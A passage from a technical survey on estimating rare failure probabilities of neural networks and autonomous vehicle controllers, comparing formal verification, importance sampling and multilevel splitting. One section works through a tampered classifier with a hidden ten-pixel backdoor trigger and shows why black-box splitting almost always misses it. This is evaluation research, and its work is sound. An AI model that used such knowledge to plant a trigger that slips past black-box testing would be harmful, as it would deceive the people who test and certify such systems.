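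This check can miss false proofs if nobody finds a counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

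Another gap is that most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks round to finite precision, so an input very close to the boundary may behave differently in practice. Verifying the rounded network directly is possible but harder in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that this problem is PSPACE-hard, a class believed to be more difficult than NP.

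### Proving how often a property fails

Quantitative verification aims to prove bounds on the failure probability. One method extends branch-and-bound. The verifier divides the region into pieces and sorts them into those proved safe, those proved to fail everywhere, and those it can't decide. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the failing pieces, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided ones.

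In the example network, suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1 and failure means that f exceeds 0.4. This happens when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true probability is 0.1. If the interval from −1 to 1 is divided into equal pieces, only the pieces that contain an edge of the failure region remain undecided. With 16 pieces, two contain an edge and none lies wholly inside the region, so the probability is between 0 and 0.125. With 32 pieces, the range is 0.0625 to 0.125.

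With more inputs, the edge becomes a surface that passes through many more pieces. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the computation needed for this kind of subdivision grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on neurons instead of inputs, as yes-or-no verifiers often do.

Counting violations exactly is harder still. In the 3-SAT network, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations counts the satisfying assignments. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) uses a correspondence of this kind to prove that counting violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) had already shown that the problem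 is #P-hard for binarized networks, a restricted type that works with only two values. The NPAQ tool translates such networks into logical formulas and counts the formulas' solutions. According to *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), its uses include measuring how well the trigger planted by a trojan attack works.

The table compares these guarantees with a splitting estimate.

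| | Yes-or-no proof | Exact or bounded probability | Splitting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Correct software, and rounding that makes no difference | The same, plus a stated reference distribution | A stated reference distribution, a score that leads to the failures, and particles that move far enough |
| Cost | Exponential in the number of unstable neurons at worst | At least as hard in the worst case, and often exponential in the number of inputs | Particles × moves × levels, with one network run per move |
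| Access | Weights and architecture | Weights and architecture | Outputs only, although gradients help |
| What "no violation found" means | With a finished proof, no violation exists in the region; without one, nothing follows | The probability is below the proven upper bound | No particle reached a failure, so failures are rare if the assumptions hold |

### A trigger that the score doesn't reveal

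The assumption about the score can fail completely. Suppose someone has tampered with an image classifier so that it mislabels an image whenever ten particular pixels are all unusually bright. The reference distribution is uniform noise on every pixel, and we rescale the noise on the ten pixels to run from 0 to 1. One extra neuron can implement the trigger:

ReLU(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀ − 9.547)

where gᵢ is the rescaled noise on the i-th trigger pixel. The neuron outputs exactly zero unless the sum exceeds 9.547, which happens with probability 0.453¹⁰/10!, or about 10⁻¹⁰. When the neuron does switch on, a large weight carries the score past the failure threshold of zero. The rest of the network ignores these ten pixels, and its score varies with the other pixels but never rises above −1.

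An adaptive splitting run might use 1,000 particles, keep the best tenth at each level, apply 100 moves to every particle after each refill and stop once the running estimate falls below P_min = 10⁻¹². The particles' scores rise toward −1 through changes to the other pixels, and brighter trigger pixels do not raise the score. The estimate falls tenfold at each level, so the run stops after 13 levels and returns zero. It has then evaluated about 1.2 million images, each with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of containing the trigger, so at most about one run in 8,000 will find a failure. From any other run, we would wrongly conclude that the failure probability is below 10⁻¹², when it is actually 10⁻¹⁰.

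Adding particles or moves helps only as much as adding direct samples would. If the rest of the network gave lower scores to images with brighter trigger pixels, splitting would do even worse, because each round would discard the particles closest to the trigger.

If the same 1.2 million images had been independent direct samples with no failures, the rule of three would put the failure probability below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The limit reported from the splitting run is 2.5 million times lower, and that entire difference depends on the score guiding samples toward failures.

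The task is much easier for a verifier with access to the weights. The input to the extra neuron ranges from −9.547 to 0.453, so the neuron is unstable and the verifier can treat its on and off cases separately. In the on case, almost any input is a counterexample.

Real triggers may be spread over many neurons, but the competition provides some evidence that verifiers can find hidden failures. Its SoundnessBench problems include counterexamples planted so that projected gradient descent, a standard attack, is unlikely to find them. A baseline tool that relied on this attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. No splitting method took part, so we can't tell how well one would have done.

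### Why queries alone can't rule it out

Any method that only feeds inputs to the network and observes the outputs can miss a rare failure, however it chooses the inputs. Suppose the input region is divided into M cells of equal probability, and the network fails everywhere in one randomly chosen cell but behaves like a safe network in all the others. Its failure probability is p = 1/M. Until a query lands in the bad cell, every output matches the safe network's, so the outputs don't show which of the unchecked cells is bad. Since n queries can check at most n cells, the chance of finding the failure is at most n/M, or np.

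A 95% chance of finding the failure therefore takes at least 0.95/p queries, or 9.5 billion for the trigger above. Direct sampling needs about 3/p, so if we assume nothing about the network, no query-based method can reduce the number of queries by more than a factor of about three. Splitting can do thousands of times better than direct sampling on other networks because their scores rise as inputs approach failure.

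SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, works only from queries. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs and claims a proof if neither violates the property. Its developer describes these claims as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong. The organisers marked two of its 21 answers on an image-generation benchmark as incorrect.

### What a Lipschitz constant adds

Queries become more informative if we know how fast the score can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

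|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L × (the largest difference between x and y in any one input)

for all x and y. A single query then tells us something about a whole neighbourhood. The handwritten 4 in the previous section had a score of −3.5, and each pixel could change by at most 0.1. If L is below 35, no allowed change can raise the score to zero, so one query proves the image safe.

The same reasoning can exclude a trigger. In the example, the score is at most −1 when the ten pixels add up to 9.547, and it must reach zero by the time they all equal 1. Getting there means raising each pixel by 0.0453, so the score must rise by at least 22 per unit increase in every pixel. A network with a Lipschitz constant below 22 on this scale can't contain this trigger.

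Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, turn this into an algorithm for estimating failure probabilities:

1. Query the centre of a cube with side h. Scores elsewhere in the cube differ from the score at the centre by at most Lh/2.
2. If the centre is further than Lh/2 above the failure threshold, count the whole cube as failing. If it is further than that below the threshold, count the cube as safe.
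3. Otherwise, cut the cube into smaller cubes by halving every side, and repeat.

After n queries, the algorithm gives a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability. The bounds are certain if we can calculate the probability of each cube. Otherwise, we can estimate these probabilities by sampling inputs, without running the network again. If the score also isn't too flat near the threshold, the gap between the bounds shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(d−1)), where d ≥ 2 is the number of input variables. Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a better rate under the same assumptions.

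At this rate, the method is useful only when the number of inputs is small. Reducing the gap tenfold takes ten times as many queries with two inputs, 10,000 times as many with five, and 10⁷⁸³ times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Ignoring constants, a gap of 10⁻⁶ takes a million queries with two inputs and 10²⁴ with five.

We also can't safely estimate the Lipschitz constant from queries, because the steepest part of the function may be inside the trigger region that the queries missed. Multiplying bounds for the individual layers gives a valid constant, but this requires the weights, and the result is often far too loose. Developers can also train networks to have a small constant. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that its tighter bounds outperform strong branch-and-bound verifiers on such networks without any branching.

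Engineers face a similar problem when they replace a slow simulator with a surrogate, a rough approximation fitted to a few runs. In *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, Bousquet (2024) notes that most surrogate-based estimates have guarantees only in the limit of many runs, which is of little use when each run is slow. For safety certification he wants a conservative estimate, meaning an upper bound within the same order of magnitude as the true probability. The only certain bounds he knows of require assumptions about the function's shape or smoothness.

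Monotonicity is one assumption that helps. If raising any input can only bring failure closer, a single safe point shows that every point with equal or lower inputs is also safe. But neural networks often lack such properties. The competition included 50 problems on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

### Choosing between them and combining them

The case for verification is strongest when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who knows which input triggers a failure will use it every time, so it doesn't matter that random noise would produce it with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰. Verification also covers failures that nobody thought to build a score for. The leading tools settled every ACAS Xu problem in the competition, so for networks that small there is little reason to accept a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

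Webb and colleagues argue that most applications neither need a full proof nor can realistically get one. These applications need a failure probability below some acceptable limit, and splitting can estimate that probability for any architecture the tester can run. Verifiers also tend to handle tiny changes to a single image, while a splitting estimate can be made for whatever conditions the system will meet in use.

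Quantitative verification would give both a failure rate and a proof, so it is the best of the three where it is computationally feasible. At present, it is feasible mostly for small or specially designed networks.

Many verifiers already search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, since finding one makes the proof unnecessary. The competition's baseline tool only ran this search and then tried once to bound the output without branching, and it solved 46% of the main-track problems. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) improves the search within branch-and-bound and finds inputs much closer to the worst case than projected gradient descent does. A splitting run could serve as the search and would also estimate how common the failures are.

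Sampling can also help count violations. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* includes an algorithm that samples violations and uses their median to shrink the problem, repeating this until an exact counter can solve it. The algorithm produces a lower bound on the violation rate.

We can get an upper bound by having a verifier remove the parts of the region it can prove safe and sampling only from the rest. Suppose it proves that 99.9% of the reference distribution is safe. If 3,000 independent samples from the remaining 0.1% contain no failures, the failure probability there is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, and the overall probability is below 10⁻⁶. Without the verifier, direct sampling would need three million samples without a failure to reach the same bound. This argument doesn't use a score, so the bound holds even if failures depend on a hidden trigger. Splitting on the remaining 0.1%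 could give a much smaller estimate, but that estimate would again depend on the score.

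## Vehicles and other controllers tested in simulation

A self-driving car rarely crashes because of one bad input. Sensor noise makes it brake slightly late, another driver reacts, and the collision comes a few seconds later. Every action of the controller changes what its sensors pick up next, so we have to score whole runs instead of single inputs. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the probability of a run as a product over time steps:

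p(run) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) p(oₜ | sₜ, xₜ) π(aₜ | oₜ, xₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

At step t, the world is in state sₜ and a disturbance xₜ occurs, such as a gust of wind. The controller receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to its policy π, and the world moves to its next state. The failure probability is the total probability of all runs that fail.

If the policy is deterministic, all the randomness has to come from the starting state, the disturbances, the sensors or the world's response. Without any randomness, every run would be the same and the failure probability would be 0 or 1.

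### Treating a run as one long input

The simplest way to apply splitting is to treat all the random numbers in a simulation run as one long input and change them by Markov chain moves, as engineers do when studying buildings in earthquakes. If a flight lasts 200 time steps and each step adds noise to six sensor readings, the input is a list of 1,200 numbers.

This method only needs a way to set the simulator's random numbers and read off a score. It helps if the same random numbers always produce the same run. Otherwise, each move also redraws the hidden randomness, so fewer moves stay above the level. Driving software often isn't repeatable, because its components run in parallel and exchange messages in no fixed order.

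Each move requires a full simulation. A small change early in a run can alter everything that follows, so large moves tend to lose whatever brought the run close to failure.

### Branching from saved states

Branching keeps the beginning of a successful run and simulates only a new ending. According to López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, the simulator must be able to resume from a saved state and continue with fresh randomness that is independent across restarts. The full algorithm below follows Gozzo's version for N runs, with the rules for ties and extinction that make the estimate exactly unbiased. The final threshold is a score that every failing run reaches.

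1. Simulate N runs until each one fails, finishes safely or reaches the time limit. Save the complete state whenever a run reaches a new highest score. Set the running estimate to 1.
2. Score each run by the highest value it reached, and set the level to the K-th lowest of these scores.
3. If the level is at or above the final threshold, go to step 7.
4. Remove every run that never got above the level. If there are R of them, multiply the running estimate by (N − R)/N. If no runs remain, stop and return zero.
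5. For each removed run, pick a survivor at random. Copy it up to and including its first step above the level, load the state saved at that step, and simulate the rest with new random numbers.
6. Go back to step 2.
7. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of the N runs that fail.

The first step saves many states because the levels aren't set until the runs have finished. When a run first rises above a level, its score is always the highest it has reached so far, so the algorithm only needs to save states that set a new high. With fixed levels, one saved state per crossing is enough.

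Suppose runs last ten seconds and a survivor first crosses the level after seven. Branching then takes three seconds of simulation, while changing the list of random numbers takes ten seconds per move and usually many moves. But branching only works if something random happens after the crossing. If chance determines only the weather and the cars' starting positions, the tester has to change those with Markov chain moves instead.

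In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) applied branching to two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road. Both start moving into the same free space in the middle lane, and one can detect the other's intention and turn back. The algorithm uses levels fixed in advance and copies the survivors as evenly as it can. With 1,000 particles and 300 survivors, it makes three copies of each survivor and a fourth copy of 100 chosen at random, which adds less random variation than drawing all 1,000 independently from the survivors.

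The model also includes events that happen at random times. The simulator times them with an exponentially distributed countdown and draws a new countdown after every restart. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the time remaining on an exponential countdown doesn't depend on how long it has already run. For other kinds of timers it does, so *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) includes the timers' current values in each simulated state.

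Saved states can also be used to compare recovery policies. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, restarts the same near-critical states of a wireless network under several policies to see which one best prevents failure. His version of splitting launches runs from each level until enough have reached the next level, instead of launching a fixed number. This guards against losing every run at a difficult level, but it slightly biases the estimate because the stopping point depends on the results.

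### Distance, time to collision and robustness

The usual score for collisions is based on the smallest distance between two vehicles during a run. Distance does not reflect speed, so many testers instead use time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another has a time to collision of two seconds if it is closing at 10 metres per second, and ten seconds if it is closing at 2 metres per second. Lower values are more dangerous, so the splitting score is the smallest time to collision with its sign reversed.

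Requirements that involve more than distance are often written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Its robustness function turns such a statement into a number that is positive if the run satisfies it and negative if the run violates it. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. The rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment becomes

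robustness = min over t of max( d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100 )

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate this number. Suppose one pair of aircraft comes within 600 feet horizontally and 50 vertically, and another comes within 400 and 190. Their robustness values are 100 and 90, so the second pair looks closer to a violation. If we divide each margin by its limit, the values become 0.2 and 0.9, and the first pair looks much closer. The choice of units can therefore decide which runs the algorithm copies.

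Some requirements produce a score that works for finished runs but is useless for deciding which runs to branch. For example, a car might have to come within 10 feet of its goal within 100 seconds. The robustness of this requirement is the maximum over time of 10 minus the distance to the goal. If every run starts 1,000 feet away, robustness starts at −990 and can only rise. With the sign reversed, every run has its highest score at the first step, even if it later fails, so all the runs tie and the algorithm stops. A better score would measure how far the car has fallen behind schedule. López and Azarbahram suggest something similar for networks, based on the time left before a recovery deadline.

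The saved state must also record how much of the requirement the run has already met or broken. In López's example, the network fails if a delay remains too long throughout a grace period, so the state includes a count of the steps for which it has been too long. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) notes that building a score for a temporal-logic property is hard to automate, so users have to do it by hand.

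Any of these scores can mislead. Time to collision is the same on a dry road and in heavy rain, even though a car is less likely to stop in time in the rain. The ideal score, called the committor, is the probability that the run will eventually fail. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that such substitute measures aren't accurate enough to reproduce failure situations when testers use them to guide the search for dangerous scenarios.

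### A driver-assistance system in 2019

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) was an early application of adaptive multilevel splitting to a complete driving system. It tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source system that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways. Norden and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the CARLA driving simulator and forced its components to run in a fixed order so that the runs were repeatable.

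In each simulation, OpenPilot drove for up to ten seconds on a kilometre of highway with five other cars. The input had 426 numbers: four for the weather, 18 for the cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 weights in the neural network that drove the other cars. All of these were drawn at random before the run, so the algorithm used Markov chain moves instead of branching. The score was the smallest time to collision, and any run that scored below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure, so the failures included some near misses.

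The failure rate was about one in 10,000 simulations, or one in 1,250 miles. At this threshold, the variance of the splitting estimate was up to ten times lower than that of direct sampling with the same number of runs. Direct sampling was more efficient for probabilities above about 10⁻³. The earlier calculation gave a lower crossover point, around 10⁻⁴, but it assumed 100 Markov chain steps per replacement. With fewer steps, the crossover point is higher.

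The reference value came from about 160,000 direct simulations. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, these would produce only about 16 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of about 25%. The rate also applies only to the simulated traffic. CARLA couldn't simulate the radar that most cars with OpenPilot have, and the test left out the system that monitors the driver's attention.

Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with direct sampling, counting the runs spent on splitting. They also examined the failures to find their causes. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated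 into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure.

### Gradual tilts and learned warps

The following year, *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard levels with a smooth weighting that increasingly favors runs close to failure. Tit and colleagues later used the same kind of weighting for classifiers. At stage k, the density of a run x is proportional to ρₖ(x), the reference density multiplied by e^(−βₖV(x)). V(x) measures how far the run is from failing and is 0 for failures, and βₖ increases at each stage. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again moves the particles.

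The estimate is still a product of ratios between successive normalising constants, but the method calculates each ratio from two populations instead of one:

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ (old population's average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)) ÷ (new population's average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ))

This is called bridge sampling, and it works best when the two distributions overlap a lot. To increase the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a normalizing flow at each stage, an invertible neural network that warps the population until it looks like a standard Gaussian. Warping both distributions to nearly the same shape brings them closer together and makes it easier for the particles to move. The warping adds only two simulator runs per particle at each stage, since training the network takes no simulations.

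Sinha and colleagues compared four methods on six problems. For each problem, they gave every method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows their results converted to relative errors.

| Problem | Random inputs | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Adaptive splitting | Tilt without warps | Tilt with warps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
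| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The rockets are the clearest example of splitting over a sequence of disturbances. The 100 inputs describe the wind gusts during a landing, and failure means touching down more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. Adaptive splitting did well here. For the first rocket, its error was about a sixth of direct sampling's.

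It did badly on MountainCar, in which a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified this network, but only for cars that start at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the network failed 16 times in a million. The failures lie in a thin, curved region where particles have trouble moving.

Splitting probably did about as well as direct sampling on this problem, although it looks worse in the table. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and direct sampling's measured error of 49% was probably lucky, since 100,000 runs should give an error of about 79% at this probability. Matching direct sampling is still a poor result for a method that is meant to be much better. The smaller gaps in the table, such as those between splitting and the warped method on the rockets, could also be due to chance.

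The last two rows compare two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car from images. Their average rewards were almost the same, at 903 and 899, but the first was more than twice as likely to receive a very low reward. The simulator provided no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted an approximate model to supply them.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used importance sampling instead of levels. A controller usually fails many times early in training, so they trained a neural network on those failures to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. They used its predictions to choose starting conditions for testing the finished controller, and corrected the estimated failure rate for this choice.

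Each starting condition x leads to failure with some probability f(x), because the run is also random. The estimate has the lowest variance when the tester samples each x in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is its normal probability. If one start fails 1% of the time and another 0.01%, the tester should multiply the first one's normal probability by a factor ten times as large as the second's, although the first fails a hundred times as often.

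The tests used a simulated racing car, which failed when it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed when it fell over. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure and the number needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| | Find a failure: direct | Find a failure: with predictor | Estimate the rate: direct | Estimate the rate: with predictor |
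|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. The speedup was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to account for every dangerous start, while a search needs to find only one.

The method relies on the finished controller failing in ways similar to its weaker versions. If it fails in a new way, in situations the predictor rates as safe, most estimates will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running direct sampling, which at most doubles the computation and would reveal the problem if the new failures are common enough.

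They didn't compare their method with subset simulation because, they said, their failure signal was binary and didn't show how close a run came to failing. But the humanoid counts as fallen when its head drops below a certain height, so its lowest head height during a run would have been a natural score. For the car, the score could have been the distance to the wall. Splitting might therefore have worked on both problems, although we don't know how well.

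### Learned samplers since 2024

More recent work has mostly replaced Markov chain moves with neural networks that learn to generate dangerous disturbances. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer's 2024 method chooses each disturbance based on the current state. For instance, it learns to push a balancing pendulum further in the direction the pendulum is already leaning. It then corrects the estimate with importance weights, each of which is the product of one ratio per time step. On four simulated systems, the method was more accurate than direct sampling and other forms of importance sampling.

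Delecki and colleagues argue that Markov chain methods, including those of Norden and Sinha, are generally feasible only with few inputs, unless expert knowledge or a differentiable system is available. The OpenPilot test had 426 inputs, but it may not contradict this claim. The main patterns among OpenPilot's failures involved weather and relative speed, so most of the 404 inputs that were network weights may have mattered little.

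Diffusion-based failure sampling is closer to splitting. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, based its adaptive thresholds partly on adaptive multilevel splitting. In each round, the method generates disturbance sequences, runs the simulator and sets a new threshold that the most dangerous 30% or 50% reach. It then trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used to generate images, on all the sequences so far that meet that round's threshold. The model can generate entirely new sequences instead of making small changes to old ones.

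One system tested was a lunar lander controller with 400 random inputs and a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Collecting a reference set of failures took two billion direct runs, or 520 days on one processor core. After 100,000 runs, about two thirds of the diffusion model's samples were failures, and they covered 88% of the reference set. For an F-16 autopilot with 1,200 inputs, coverage was 98%.

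These results show that the method is good at finding varied failures, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are. In splitting, the fraction of particles that pass a level estimates a conditional probability because the particles follow the reference distribution restricted to the region above the previous level. The diffusion model's samples follow a learned distribution, so multiplying the fractions would not give the failure probability. Correcting for this would require importance weights, which could vary enormously with 1,200 inputs. The study compared the method with two other techniques but not with splitting.

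*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. The table compares direct sampling to the trained diffusion model and to adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures.

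| Method | Runs after training | Runs that ended in a collision | Average log-probability of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |

Stress testing found far more collisions, but its average log-probability was about 1,380 lower, a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability. Only the direct runs can be used to estimate how often the truck would crash under the stated noise, and by the rule of three that probability is below 0.15%. This bound applies only to the noise that Warner and colleagues chose as an upper limit on what the sensors may produce, which was not measured on a real truck.

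They also measured how long before a collision two warning signs appeared. On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact. The braking needed to avoid a crash exceeded what the truck could manage only 0.23 seconds before impact. Required braking would therefore often be a poor score for branching, because it would identify dangerous runs too late for new randomness to change the outcome.

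*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing self-driving systems, reports industry practitioners' comments on a study that combined subset simulation with traffic scenarios learned from real data. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, and that the main difficulty was the large number of variables in a scenario.

Simulation time is another obstacle. Each truck simulation took about 47 seconds. At that speed, measuring a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 150 years on one machine. The last-particle version of splitting would take about 11 days in the ideal case but nearly three years with 100 Markov chain steps per replacement. Branching would avoid those steps, but only if the tester could save and restore the complete state of both the simulator and the truck's software.

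## How the choice of score function affects bias and variance

A score can rise too late, as the required braking did in the truck simulations, or stay flat until the moment of failure. The way the algorithm creates new particles and the criterion it uses for failure determine whether such a score biases the splitting estimate or only increases its variance.

### Fixed inputs

Adaptive splitting uses the scores only to rank inputs. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged, so the estimate stays the same.

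With fixed inputs, even how the score ranks them would not affect the variance if every new particle were drawn independently from those scoring above the current level. The relative variance derived earlier for the last-particle version is p^(−1/N) − 1 for every continuous score that ranks all failures above all other inputs.

In the example of the tampered classifier, splitting almost always missed the hidden trigger because particles move by small random changes, which almost never make ten particular pixels bright at once. With independent draws, splitting would find the trigger. After nine levels that each keep a tenth of the particles, the population would be a sample from a region with probability 10⁻⁹. The trigger images all lie in that region and together have probability 10⁻¹⁰, so about a tenth of the particles would contain the trigger.

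For fixed inputs, the score matters because it affects how easily the particles can move. A good score keeps the region above each level connected and easy for them to explore. In the two-input example where one side held 99% of the failures, independent draws would have put about the right share of particles on each side at every level, but the actual particles couldn't cross between sides.

### Trajectories and the committor

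With branching, the score affects the variance directly, because the copied beginning of a trajectory never changes. Suppose the score is time to collision, and 100 simulated cars reach the level of two seconds. Five are on a wet road and have a 20% chance of crashing. The other 95 are on a dry road and have a 0.1% chance. Nearly all the crashes will come from the five wet runs, but another simulation might have had three wet runs or eight. This variation alone gives the estimate a relative error of about 40%. Making more copies of the 100 runs doesn't reduce that error, because each copy keeps the road condition of its original.

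Using the committor as the score removes this source of error. The committor q(x) is the probability that a run now in state x will eventually fail. With this score, a car on a wet road reaches a given level while it is further from the car ahead than it would be on a dry road. All runs have the same chance of crashing when they reach that level, so it doesn't matter which of them the algorithm copies.

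The levels also have a simple meaning. If q changes continuously, a run that first reaches level L has a failure probability of exactly L, so

p = P(reach L) × L

When the score is the committor and p = 10⁻⁶, every run starts at a score of 10⁻⁶, one in ten reaches 10⁻⁵, one in a hundred reaches 10⁻⁴, and those that reach 1 have failed. Any increasing function of the committor works equally well, because only the order of the scores matters.

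Bréhier and Lelièvre give the variance for the best and worst cases when the number of particles n is large. It is p² ln(1/p)/n with the committor, which is the ideal variance derived earlier, and at most 2p(1 − p)/n with any other score, which is twice the variance of n direct samples. For p = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 particles, the relative error is 12% with the committor and could be as high as 4,500% with a bad score. A bad score can therefore eliminate the advantage of adaptive splitting, but it can't increase the variance without limit, as a bad proposal can in importance sampling.

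*Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) compared scores on small physical systems. With the committor as the score, the variance stayed close to the ideal. A simpler linear score changed the variance by a factor that did not depend on the number of particles. The most striking effect was on how long the rare trajectories appeared to take, so a poor score can also give a misleading picture of how failures happen.

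The committor usually depends on the time left. Suppose a randomly drifting quantity counts as a failure if it is above 1 at the end of the run. For standard Brownian motion, the committor is

q(t, x) = 1 − Φ( (1 − x)/√(T − t) )

where x is the current value, T − t is the time left and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At x = 0.5, the chance of failure is 31% with one unit of time left, but only about three in ten million with a hundredth of a unit left. A score equal to x treats these two situations as the same.

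Another problem with that score is that many runs rise above 1 early and fall back before the end. If only one in a thousand of the runs that cross 1 is still above it at the end, a final population of 100 will usually contain no failures, so the estimate will usually be zero. Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest a score that doesn't require knowing the committor. It equals minus the distance to the threshold when the run is below the threshold, and the fraction of the total time that has passed when the run is above it. The later levels then select runs that are above the threshold at later and later times, and every run that reaches a score of 1 is a failure.

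### Estimates that are wrong on average

For branching trajectories, the choice of score does not bias the estimate as long as every failure passes the top level. With fixed inputs, adaptive levels add the small bias described earlier. An estimate can still be wrong on average if it measures the wrong event.

This can happen when the top level is not the failure event. If the algorithm counts every run above the top level as a failure, but only half of those runs fail, the estimate is twice the true probability unless the tester corrects for the harmless runs as described earlier. The algorithm can also miss failures, which is harder to notice. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest vehicle, and a simulated car hits a pedestrian on an empty road. The run never reaches the top level, so an algorithm that checks for failures only above that level misses it. The tester can fix this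 by giving any run the highest possible score at the moment it fails. The estimate is then correct on average, although splitting finds these sudden failures no more efficiently than direct sampling.

Bias can also come from the judge that decides which outputs are failures. Suppose harmful answers have probability 10⁻⁶, and the judge catches all of them but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Splitting will then correctly estimate the probability of a flagged answer, which is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the probability of harm. People who read the final population will find that about 99% of the answers are harmless, and they can correct the estimate by multiplying it by the 1% that are harmful, though they would have to read several thousand answers to measure that 1% well. If the judge misses harmful answers, these never appear in the final population, so reading it can't correct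 for them.

Counting failures with a surrogate model instead of the real system causes the same kind of bias. Using the surrogate only as a score does not cause this bias, because the estimate still counts failures of the real system.

### Estimates that are right on average but usually too low

An unbiased estimator can still give estimates that are nearly always too low when the score hides one way of failing. Bréhier and colleagues connect this to "apparent bias", a known phenomenon in splitting.

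Imagine a language model that can give a harmful answer to a request in two ways. On route A, it starts with suspicious details, so a judge's score rises as the answer goes on. Only 0.1% of answers take this route, but 10% of them end in harm. The other 99.9% take route B. They look harmless and their scores stay flat, but one in 10,000 turns harmful in its last sentence. The total failure probability is

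0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002

and each route contributes half.

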